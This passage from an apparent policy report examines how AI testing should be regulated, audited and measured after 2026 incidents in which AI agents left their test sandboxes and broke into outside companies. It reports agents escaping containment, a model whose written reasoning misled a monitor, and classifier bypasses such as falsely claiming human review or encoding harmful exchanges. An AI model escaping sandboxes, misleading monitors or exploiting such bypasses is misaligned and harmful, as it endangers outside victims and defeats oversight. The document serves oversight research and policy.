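The Act imposes extra duties for the most capable models because they may pose what it calls systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and hacking among these risks, and the Hugging Face incident involved both. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists that the Act requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar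 OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

The Act itself requires developers to evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, but the requirement to use outside evaluators comes from Appendix 3.5 of the code of practice. The code is voluntary, gives companies one accepted way to comply with the Act, and has been signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or an early search finds nobody suitable. Because there are so few qualified testers, a company might find the second exception easy to claim.

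#### Whether the Act covers tests at all

The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that legal experts therefore doubt that the Act applies to the summer's incidents. A Commission official disagrees, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official accepts that the rules do not apply during the test phase, but says they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

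Both readings have awkward results. If the sceptics are right, a developer could be fined for a weak safeguard in a finished product but not for letting an unreleased model with no safeguards break into a European company. If the official is right, the law covers a test only once the sandbox fails, so the Commission could punish an escape but could not demand better containment beforehand. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who describe a third possibility, treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That would give the Commission a say in how developers prepare their tests, but a court would probably find this argument the hardest to reconcile with the exemption.

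The British test might be an easier case for the Commission than the others because AISI deliberately let the agents use the live internet, which looks a lot like testing in real-world conditions. But AISI is a foreign government body and did not develop either model.

#### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their extra duties. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring it information that a company would not volunteer.

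In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions about the incidents, including how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

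Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing their replies. Nobody has yet received a fine. The proceedings could lead to a trade dispute, because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) presents the case as a test of how far the Act reaches.

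### Duties on the testers themselves

According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen has included independent evaluators among the organisations that lost control of agents. But the EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to the companies that provide the models, not to contractors that only test them. New York's law also applies to developers. None of these laws appears to require a company such as Irregular to seal its network, monitor its test runs or tell a victim what happened. For now, a tester's main obligations come from its customers, although general law on negligence and data protection may also apply.

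Brundage and colleagues would change this by having governments set up an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. This non-profit would write standards for testers, subject to government approval, and withdraw accreditation from those that fall short. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Such a body could add containment to its standards and inspect a contractor's sandbox without waiting for a customer to complain. It would need staff who understand these sandboxes, but developers and testers are already competing to hire them.

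### How much an audit should prove

The accord, the Illinois law and the EU code all provide for outside checks, but these can range from a few days of prompting a model to months spent among the developer's staff. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly concern one system. At AAL-2 they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's word and look at risks across the organisation. They take still less for granted at AAL-3, and at AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible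 and call for research and trials to develop them.

If a developer says that all its hacking tests run offline, an auditor at AAL-1 might accept this and concentrate on the model. At AAL-2, the auditor would probably ask for the network settings and some traffic logs. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to establish that nobody had altered the logs or hidden other machines. An AAL-2 audit might have been enough to expose the open connections in Anthropic's 2026 tests.

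A law or accord that required an audit without naming a level would let the company choose an undemanding one. Findings also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want them to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An annual audit like the one Illinois has chosen suits matters that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, but it would be nearly useless for checking whether a particular sandbox is closed. Brundage and colleagues propose continuous automated checks for matters like that.

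### Binding or voluntary rules

Voluntary rules are quicker to produce than binding ones. The American agencies published their practices exactly three months after Hugging Face announced its break-in, whereas the EU could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until two years after the AI Act passed. Legislators writing in 2024 could hardly have anticipated hundreds of agents cooperating to attack a company, and the Act's exemption for testing now looks badly placed.

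A shortage of experts is also a reason not to make audits compulsory, at least for now. If every frontier developer had to hire an auditor next month, most would have to choose between a few small organisations and larger firms with little experience of the work. Brundage and colleagues support wider auditing but worry that it could become a "checkbox exercise". Anthropic, for instance, would have ticked yes on a form asking whether the Irregular tests were offline.

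One argument for binding rules is that some companies do little voluntarily. Microsoft has agreed to let the American centre test its models but has not signed the accord, and any of the six companies that did sign can stop complying without breaking the law. Google said nothing publicly about its three break-ins until a newspaper asked. Voluntary rules also put careful companies at a disadvantage, because a developer that delays a release for another month of testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

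Legal compulsion also has limits. The Commission already had a legal right to incident reports but still learned of some cases from newspapers. A company can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed, so a duty to report achieves little without a duty to monitor tests and keep the logs.

Law is much better suited to some duties than to others. An inspector needs no special knowledge of AI to check whether a tester ran a connection check, kept its logs or told a victim about a break-in, and what counts as compliance will be the same next year. How to test a model for recklessness is still a research question, and a statute that fixed today's method would probably preserve a bad one. Governments could therefore make the first group of duties compulsory now, for testers as well as developers, and leave test methods to standards that experts can revise. They could begin without new legislation through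 public purchasing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the frontier AI they buy, with the strictest terms for uses such as health and defence.

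## Evidence that outside testing and inspection change conduct

Requiring audits makes sense only if companies behave differently afterwards. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, examines whether they do. Stephen Casper and three co-authors reviewed 449 reports that government institutes, academics and testing organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

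The study narrowed these to 211 adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer, each describing something that might be a credible safety hazard. The standard for this was the developers' own public safety frameworks, so a company can't easily object that its critics made up the threshold. Of the 211 findings, 179 also met the study's predefined criteria for significant risk.

The paper identified no adequate public response from the company for 154 of those 179 findings, or 86%. To count as adequate, a response had to be a specific mitigation in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and link it explicitly to the finding.

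Policymakers are known to have taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action. The public record therefore gave developers little reason to expect a regulator to step in if they ignored an outside tester.

### Why a missing response does not prove inaction

The 86% figure measures missing evidence, so the paper concludes only that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently, "attributably and verifiably". A company could have acted on a finding and still be among the 154. It might have repaired a flaw without announcing it, since describing the repair can help attackers look for variants. It might also have announced a new safeguard without saying whose test prompted it, or retrained a classifier in response to many reports at once.

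Sometimes the researchers who found a flaw announce its repair. In September 2025, researchers at the security firm Radware said that OpenAI had patched a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that could have let attackers extract data from Gmail accounts connected to the agent, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025). Under the study's definition, the repair counts only if OpenAI also documents it and credits Radware.

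The sample may also leave out some of the most successful tests. Evaluators share many of their results with companies privately, as METR did with its 26-page report to Anthropic. If a company fixes a flaw before anyone publishes it, a study of published reports may never include that finding. Findings from August 2026 are hard to judge because companies had only about three months to respond before the study came out.

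Other errors could make companies look more responsive than they were. An announced safeguard may not work, and the company may have planned it anyway because its own testers had found the same problem. If the announcements are true, the share of findings that companies acted on is plausibly between 14% and nearly 100%, but the share in which the outside test led to the change could be below 14%. For jailbreaks and software flaws, someone could narrow this range by trying the original attack on the current product. If the attack still works, the company hasn't fixed the flaw, and if it fails, somebody probably has, though perhaps not because of the report.

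Poor disclosure has been a problem for some time. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. Scores ranged from 13.3% to 83.3%, and third-party reporting was one of the weakest areas. A company that publishes little will look unresponsive whatever it does. That is fair, because its customers can't tell whether it has fixed the product they are using.

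### Findings that led to fixes

Outside tests have led to repairs in some well-documented cases. In July 2025 the American centre, CAISI, examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse the web and act for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

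The combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

Britain's AISI worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025 it attacked the company's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked them again. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports, and in response OpenAI changed its product, changed how it enforced its rules, and retrained its classifiers. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different harmful requests. Developing one also set off so many alarms that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account.

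Both institutes also tested the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that testers got past an early version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the material, and that Anthropic patched this weakness. Another attack encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers didn't recognise them. Anthropic judged a patch too narrow and restructured its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack.

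Both accounts come from the companies themselves, which published them on the same day, and neither company reports a finding it chose not to act on. Even AISI's favourable opinion of the improved safeguards comes from OpenAI's summary. Still, the accounts are fairly credible because the companies admit specific weaknesses and the institutes could contradict them. They show that outside testing can improve a product, but not how often it does.

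They also describe unusually favourable conditions. The testers had access to unreleased safeguards, helpful-only models and, in Anthropic's case, the classifiers' scores, and both partnerships lasted months. Most testing of new models doesn't involve outsiders. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards and found that developers had done 68% of them internally.

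The flaws in these cases were also relatively easy to fix. Engineers can patch software or retrain a classifier without holding back the whole model. A finding about a model's behaviour may have no quick fix, and acting on it could mean delaying a release. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra despite AISI's findings. None of the repairs concerned the containment of a test environment, which failed in 2026.

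### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Stronger evidence comes from industries with many similar sites and a longer history of inspection. In Gujarat, India, plants that could cause heavy pollution must submit a yearly audit by a certified outside firm. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution and reports the results to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether changing this arrangement would make reports more honest and plants cleaner.

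The existing system already had rules against cheating. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Yet the average audit cost about 24,000 rupees, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the required measurements.

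All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years. The table compares the two systems with AI testing.

| | Usual audits in Gujarat | Reformed audits | Frontier AI testing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | Usually the developer |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees | The developer, donors or a government |
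| Check on the auditor | Possible loss of certification | Engineers repeat 20% of readings, unannounced | No regular check |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year | None known |
| False reports of compliance | 29% of readings | About 5% | Unknown |

To check the auditors' reports, independent engineers measured the same pollutants at the same points, typically about ten days later in the reformed group. They also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors under that system had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a perfect result.

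The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from better auditors joining the new system.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. If pollution followed a bell curve, this would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants reduced their emissions most. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the utilities of roughly one plant in ten.

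Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because repeat measurements give an auditor little reason to be strict if plants can still hire whoever is most lenient, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the work. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

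The conflict of interest probably carries over to AI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that developers control the terms of an evaluation whether they invite the evaluator or pay for the work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of its November assessors' teams. The Gujarat reform took a similar choice away from the plants. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't neutral.

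The method of checking auditors is harder to copy for AI models. Two engineers who sample the same chimney with standard equipment should get similar results, so a large gap between their readings is evidence of a bad audit. Tests of a model's behaviour aren't standardised in this way, so a disagreement like the one between OpenAI and AISI over Astra doesn't show that either test was bad.

A second evaluator could still check simple facts, such as whether a test machine can reach the internet or whether the logs of a run are complete. Even these checks might have to be unannounced. Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their audits and could run their filters just for the day, but the repeat visits came without warning. Embedded evaluators at an AI company could make unannounced checks because they have already passed the vetting that makes surprise visits by other outsiders difficult.

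Assigning AI testers at random would also be difficult. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms were available, and most of them could do the work. AI testers are few and specialised, and sending a biology team to inspect a network would make the assessment worse. A central fund could assign testers at random only where several qualified teams exist. Sanctions matter too, because more honest reports might not have made the air any cleaner if the Gujarat regulator had never shut a plant down.

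### Random inspections in California

In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied workplace safety inspections by state inspectors in California, where the agency chose some sites in dangerous industries at random. They compared 409 inspected sites with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't.

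The US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* found that injuries and their cost fell significantly at the inspected sites, with no detectable harm to employment, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival. The study compared how each group changed over time, so a lasting difference between the groups would not by itself have produced the result. Levine (2012) told Congress that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, a claim that extends well beyond the 409 sites in the study.

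Random choice makes the comparison persuasive, because inspectors normally go where they expect trouble. One federal programme, described in Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, targets workplaces with two to four times the average American injury rate. Comparing those sites with uninspected ones would make inspections look harmful. A before-and-after comparison could overstate their benefit, since a workplace that has just had an unusually bad year would probably improve anyway. The *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparison studies can be highly inaccurate even with statistical adjustments.

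The same difficulty applies to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic admitted more outside evaluators after their agents caused serious incidents in the summer of 2026. If the companies have fewer incidents in 2027, outside evaluators may be part of the reason, but so may the companies' own repairs and luck.

The California result supports inspection by a public body that the inspected company neither chooses nor pays. It is especially relevant to containment, where an inspector could check for an open connection much as a factory inspector checks for a missing machine guard. The study provides little evidence about whether outsiders can judge a model's alignment, which is very different from a routine safety check.

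Factory hazards also change more slowly than those at an AI company. A saw without a guard stays dangerous until someone fits one, and the guard will probably still work a year later. An engineer can reopen a closed test network in minutes, so any benefit from one inspection would probably fade faster at an AI company. Random checks before a small share of test rounds would suit this hazard better than an annual visit, if inspectors could arrive quickly enough.

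### Deadlines for drug reviews

Drug regulators, like AI testers, are also short of time. American law sets deadlines for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to decide on new medicines. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved under pressure from these deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* lists several drugs approved just before their deadlines, including the painkiller Vioxx, which left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and the diabetes drug Rezulin, which left in 2000 because of liver problems.

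The FDA disputed the analysis, saying that its own records of approval times differed from Carpenter's, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. This objection is serious because the study depends on sorting drugs by approval date, and a few wrong dates could put a withdrawn drug in the wrong group. The agency's head of drug evaluation also denied that the FDA would approve a medicine before it was ready. The researchers rechecked their statistics and stood by the findings.

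Even with correct dates, the study would not be randomised. Reviewers may take longer over drugs with ambiguous evidence, and those drugs may be riskier whether or not there is a deadline. The study is a reason to worry about rushed reviews, but it can't show how much safer drugs would be with an extra month of review.

The parallel with AI testing is imperfect because the FDA can refuse approval, while an outside AI tester usually has no vote on the release. A deadline may push FDA staff towards approval. For SecureBio, which had four days to test Astra, the main danger was missing something or reporting it with too little confidence. The developer might then release the model because nobody had found a reason not to.

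Researchers also have much longer to learn from mistakes with drugs than with AI models. Vioxx did not change during its years on the market, so doctors could trace heart attacks back to it. AI developers change or replace their models within months, so a problem that develops slowly might not show up until the model that caused it is gone. This makes careful testing before release more valuable, but its benefits are harder to prove afterwards.

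### When safer firms seek certification

Certification could work for AI contractors too, but comparing certified firms with others can easily exaggerate its effect. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have basic defences such as firewalls and up-to-date software. If certified firms claim on their cyber insurance less often than uncertified ones, part of the reason may be that careful firms are more likely to apply.

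Suppose a country has 1,000 careful firms, of which 1% make a claim each year, and 1,000 careless firms, of which 5% do. If 800 of the careful firms and 200 of the careless ones got a certificate that had no effect, the certified firms would make 18 claims a year and the uncertified firms 42. The certified firms would make 57% fewer claims only because more of them were careful to begin with.

Insurers could reduce this bias by comparing firms of similar size, industry and previous losses, or by following the same firms before and after certification. Neither method fully removes it, because a firm may apply for a certificate just after hiring a good security manager who would have reduced its losses anyway. A better method would be to offer randomly chosen firms free help with certification, then compare all the firms that got the offer, including those that never finished, with those that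 didn't get it.

Basic defences help because many attackers repeat the same simple methods. Certifying that a contractor closes its networks and monitors its test runs might likewise prevent an incident like those in Irregular's environments. It would give less assurance against an agent that finds an unknown flaw, as OpenAI's did.

AI companies' voluntary promises raise the same doubt about cause and effect. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* found that the highest-scoring companies tended to be early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Signing early may have made these companies more diligent, or they may have signed early because they were already more diligent.

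With AI incidents, the bias could even run in the opposite direction. Anthropic and OpenAI have let in more outside evaluators than most of their competitors, but they also run some of the most capable models and have searched their records for past failures. They could therefore report more incidents than a company that lets in no outside evaluators and never searches its records.

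## How an effect on incident rates could be measured

Learning whether the new measures work requires counting the same kind of event before and after they are introduced, knowing how much testing produced each count, and estimating how many events nobody noticed. By late 2026 the United States had an official definition of the event, but almost none of the other information was public.

### What counts as an incident

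Under older definitions, a security incident involves somebody attacking a system. In March 2026 Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the federal definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The October definition of a control incident, by NIST, NSA and CISA, addresses this by treating the AI system as the source of the incident rather than its target.

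A control incident does not have to involve hacking or harm anyone outside the organisation. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves machinery without authorisation, contacts outsiders or makes a payment. They also include an agent that exploits a misconfiguration caused by human error, so the break-ins from Irregular's environments count even though people had left the connection open.

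Only "significant" uninstructed actions qualify, and the agencies ask each operator to set its own criteria and severity scores, leaving common scores to future work. The definition of a near miss, which requires a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent" risk of an incident, is even looser. In the freight-company exercise, an engineer found an open connection before any agent had started. One tester might record that as a near miss and another as routine maintenance, so one's total could be many times the other's even if safety were the same.

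Testers also have to agree on what to count. Claude Mythos 5's attack through PyPI was one incident in one run, but it involved three versions of a malicious package and affected 15 systems. The Opus 4.7 incident took four runs. Victim counts can also change during an investigation. Anthropic first wrote that its internal research model had got into several neighbouring systems, then corrected this to one. The run is the most practical unit for a rate because testers know how many runs they started. They can report the numbers of actions and victims separately.

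### How the denominator decides the answer

The published figures give very different rates depending on what they are divided by.

| Source | Runs with an incident | Divided by | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 6 | 141,006 hacking-test runs that could have reached the internet | 4.3 |
| Anthropic, September | 7 | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 0.0015 |
| Irregular | Not given | Its advanced simulations | Fewer than 10 |
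| UK AI Security Institute, July | 10 | 122 runs with internet access allowed | About 8,200 |

Anthropic's second rate is about 2,900 times lower than its first, although the models did not become any safer between July and September. The larger search included training environments, tests unrelated to hacking, and subagent logs. In most of these, a model had little reason to attack anything. A single run can also produce several transcripts. The British rate of about 8% is high partly because every agent could go online, and partly because the institute counted any unsanctioned action, not just break-ins.

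Even the denominator of 141,006 runs is ambiguous. Anthropic describes these as runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", which leaves unclear how many actually had an open connection. If only 10,000 did, the incident rate among those runs would be 60 per 100,000.

The incident rate is *e* × *s*, where *e* is the share of runs that give the agent a way out and *s* is the share of those runs in which the agent misuses it. A rate of 4 per 100,000 could mean that 1% of environments were open and agents misused the way out in 0.4% of them, or that every environment was open and agents misused the way out in 0.004%. The first tester should fix its sandboxes, while the second has well-behaved agents but much worse containment. Connection checks lower *e*, and clearer instructions and better training lower *s*, so the overall rate alone can't show which of these worked.

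Measuring incidents per agent-hour would account for differences in the length of runs. If the risk is one incident per 500,000 agent-hours, a tester would expect 0.4 incidents per 100,000 two-hour runs and 4 per 100,000 20-hour runs. Switching to the longer runs would raise the rate per run tenfold even if the agents' behaviour didn't change. But the risk per hour isn't constant. Irregular says that stray attacks usually began after hundreds of turns, so testers should report how long their runs lasted as well as the total hours.

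### Searching for incidents nobody noticed

In its first search, Anthropic saved time by having an AI agent pick out the hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access, before anyone examined the transcripts. The agent missed a set of tests that did have access, including the one with the January incident. Adding the seventh run to the original six would give the wrong rate unless the missed tests were also added to the denominator, and Anthropic hasn't published how many there were.

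The second search didn't depend on knowing which tests were online. It first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or just under 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This result doesn't rule out milder incidents, which a count of near misses would need to include.

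Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the search. A search that catches half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models, whose written reasoning had led one of Anthropic's monitors to classify the Mythos 5 attack as harmless. According to National Law Review, the October practices recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them.

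Two independent searches can be used to estimate how many incidents both missed. If one finds *a* incidents, the other finds *b*, and *c* appear in both, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*. For example, if the searches find 20 and 15 incidents, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 30. Together they found 25 different incidents, so about five are still missing. The estimate is too low if some incidents are hard to find with either search. Anthropic's two searches weren't independent, but METR's investigation could provide a better second count, because its agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents.

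The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could have searched on this scale. A small tester would do better to record from the start which environments are online.

### What six incidents can show

The Poisson distribution describes how often rare events occur when they happen independently at a steady average rate. If the expected number of incidents is *μ*, which is the rate multiplied by the number of runs, the chance of exactly *k* incidents is *μ*ᵏe^(−*μ*)/*k*!.

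The reported rate of 4.3 incidents per 100,000 runs is imprecise because it is based on only six incidents in 141,006 runs. There would be a 2.5% chance of seeing six or more incidents if the expected number were 2.2, and a 2.5% chance of seeing six or fewer if it were 13.1. Dividing these two expected numbers by 141,006 gives a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 9.3 incidents per 100,000 runs.

A tester might tighten its rules and then report no incidents. At the old rate, 70,500 runs would produce three incidents on average, and the Poisson probability of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5%, the usual threshold for a surprising result. Because the old rate is itself estimated from only six incidents, the tester would need about 91,000 runs without an incident to reach that threshold.

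A partial improvement is much harder to detect. If the rate is *r*₁ before and *r*₂ after, the number of runs needed in each period is about

7.84 × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)².

The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. To detect a halving from 4.3 per 100,000, a tester needs about 1.1 million runs before the change and the same number after. The first period alone would need nearly eight times as many runs as Anthropic reviewed in July, or 220 rounds of testing at 5,000 runs each. Those runs would also produce about 47 break-ins, which is a strong argument against waiting for the data. Detecting a 90% reduction would take only about 250,000 runs in each period.

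These numbers are optimistic because the six runs weren't independent. Four of them attacked the same company in the same exercise. Counting each exercise as one event leaves three events and widens the interval to 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000. All three exercises also came from the same contractor and had the same kind of configuration fault. If that fault counts as a single event, the interval runs from about 0.02 to 4.0 per 100,000, a more than 200-fold range.

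Clustering also increases the number of runs a comparison needs. The usual correction multiplies that number by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per exercise and *ρ* measures how much more alike two runs of one exercise are than two runs picked at random. If incidents could occur in only one exercise in a hundred and each exercise ran 1,000 times, the comparison would need about five times as many runs, or nearly six million in each period.

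Clustering can also create an apparent success. Irregular has switched off the exercise with the shared name. Removing that exercise from Anthropic's July figures would reduce the count from six runs to two, a fall of 67%, but it would not make another badly designed exercise any less likely.

### Why counts can mislead

Better monitoring finds more incidents, so the reported number can rise even when the actual number falls. If 20 incidents happen in one year and testers catch 30% of them, they report six. If only ten happen the next year but testers catch 90%, they report nine. Someone who compared only the reported totals would wrongly conclude that the new monitoring had failed.

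Incidents discovered late make the most recent period look safer than it was. The known number of incidents in January was zero at the end of July and rose to one in August. An executive of the security firm Mitiga also writes in TechRadar that Anthropic took 72 days to notice that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. He adds that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, so a victim may have deleted the evidence by the time it hears from the developer.

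Comparing periods over the same follow-up time reduces this problem. A tester could count only the incidents it discovered within six months of when they happened. This would exclude the January incident, which Anthropic took about seven months to find, but it would apply the same limit to every period.

Incident counts also depend on how much companies disclose. By the Mitiga executive's count, four developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised agent behaviour between July and October 2026. His total, which adds documented cases from other sources, is over 80. He doesn't explain his counting rules, so the gap may partly reflect a different definition. But it is large enough that a rise or fall in disclosed incidents could come entirely from companies becoming more or less open.

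Even complete incident counts wouldn't show what caused a change in the rate, because Anthropic altered its containment rules, monitors, training environments and models all in 2026. Developers also change the tasks as models improve, so next year's runs may be longer and give agents more opportunities to stray.

### Introducing measures at different times

Introducing a new measure to some testers before others is one way to separate its effect from other changes. Twelve testers could draw lots to start in January, April, July or October, three on each date. In the spring, six would be using the measure and six would not, while both groups tested the same generation of models. By autumn, all twelve would be using it. Comparing the groups within each quarter prevents a new model's better behaviour from being mistaken for an effect of the measure.

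There may not be twelve suitable testers, and one large contractor could account for most of the runs. Testers also talk to one another, so a late starter may copy an early one. Drawing lots for each new test environment would be better, since a single contractor can build hundreds.

An evaluator could randomly assign half of its environments to receive an extra check, such as a longer supervised escape trial. It would later inspect every environment just before the agents start and compare how many faults remained in each half. Nobody should leave a known fault in place for the sake of a study, so the evaluator would repair everything it found at this inspection before starting the agents. Outsiders would therefore face no more risk than usual.

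Faults are also much more common than break-ins, so a study that counts faults can be far smaller. If the extra check reduced the share of environments with a fault from 20% to 10%, about 200 environments in each group would give 80% power. These percentages are invented. A real study would need more environments because those built from the same template would share faults, but it would still be closer to hundreds of environments than to a million runs.

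The study would measure whether the extra check closes security holes, rather than whether it prevents break-ins. For network isolation the two are closely linked, because an agent that can't reach the internet can't attack anyone on it. The study would provide very little evidence about measures aimed at the model's behaviour.

### Planting faults on purpose

A monitor's catch rate is easiest to measure when the evaluator knows exactly what it should have caught. An independent team could open a connection from a test environment to a simulated internet inside a second sandbox, and record whether the tester's pre-run check found it. If the check missed it, the agent could start, and the team would record whether the live monitor raised an alarm when the agent used the connection.

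A tester might catch 54 of 60 planted faults, or 90%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Dividing the number of reported incidents by the catch rate gives an estimate of the total. In the earlier example, dividing the nine reported incidents by 90% gives the true total of ten, and dividing the previous year's six by 30% gives 20.

The correction works only if planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. It is easy to plant an open port but not a previously unknown flaw like the one in OpenAI's package server, so planted faults will tend to overstate how much a tester catches. Staff may also be more alert if they know a drill is under way, so the team should choose the dates and tell only one or two managers.

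The October practices recommend a related device, a canary, which is a decoy placed where no agent should be, such as a false password stored outside the sandbox. Any attempt to use that password shows that an agent has got out. Unlike planted faults, which test the tester, canaries detect real escapes. They raise very few false alarms because legitimate work never touches them, but they miss an agent that leaves by another route.

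### Near misses and time to detection

Counting near misses could show an improvement sooner because they are probably much more common than break-ins. If there were 50 near misses for every break-in, a tester could detect a halving of the rate with about 22,000 runs in each period instead of 1.1 million. No one has published such a ratio, so the 50 is only an illustration.

The number of near misses can fall because people stop reporting them, and it can rise because containment improves. If a tester adds a second barrier, an escape that would once have become a break-in ends at that barrier and is counted as a near miss. It therefore helps to look at near misses and break-ins together, since near misses should make up a larger share of all escapes after a real improvement in containment.

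A narrow definition of a near miss that software can apply would be more reliable than each tester's judgment of what was foreseeable. For example, any run in which the outer sandbox blocks a connection attempt could count as one near miss, however serious the attempt seemed. The log would record it even if nobody wanted to report it. Some blocked attempts will be harmless, such as a program checking for updates, but these should be about as common before a new measure as after it.

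Time to detection provides more information per incident, because a drop from three months to ten minutes is informative even when it involves only a few cases. The record needs to show when the agent first left its scope, when someone noticed, when the agent stopped, and when the victim heard about it. A monitor mainly shortens the time before someone notices, and rules about notifying victims shorten the time between the agent stopping and the victim hearing about it.

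Average detection time counts only the incidents that were detected, so a monitor that spots obvious attacks within a minute and misses everything else would have an excellent average. Evaluators can avoid this problem by planting faults, because they know when each one started and can include those the monitor never found. With 60 planted faults, they could report the share the monitor caught within five minutes, an hour and a day.

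### Repeating the same test on every model

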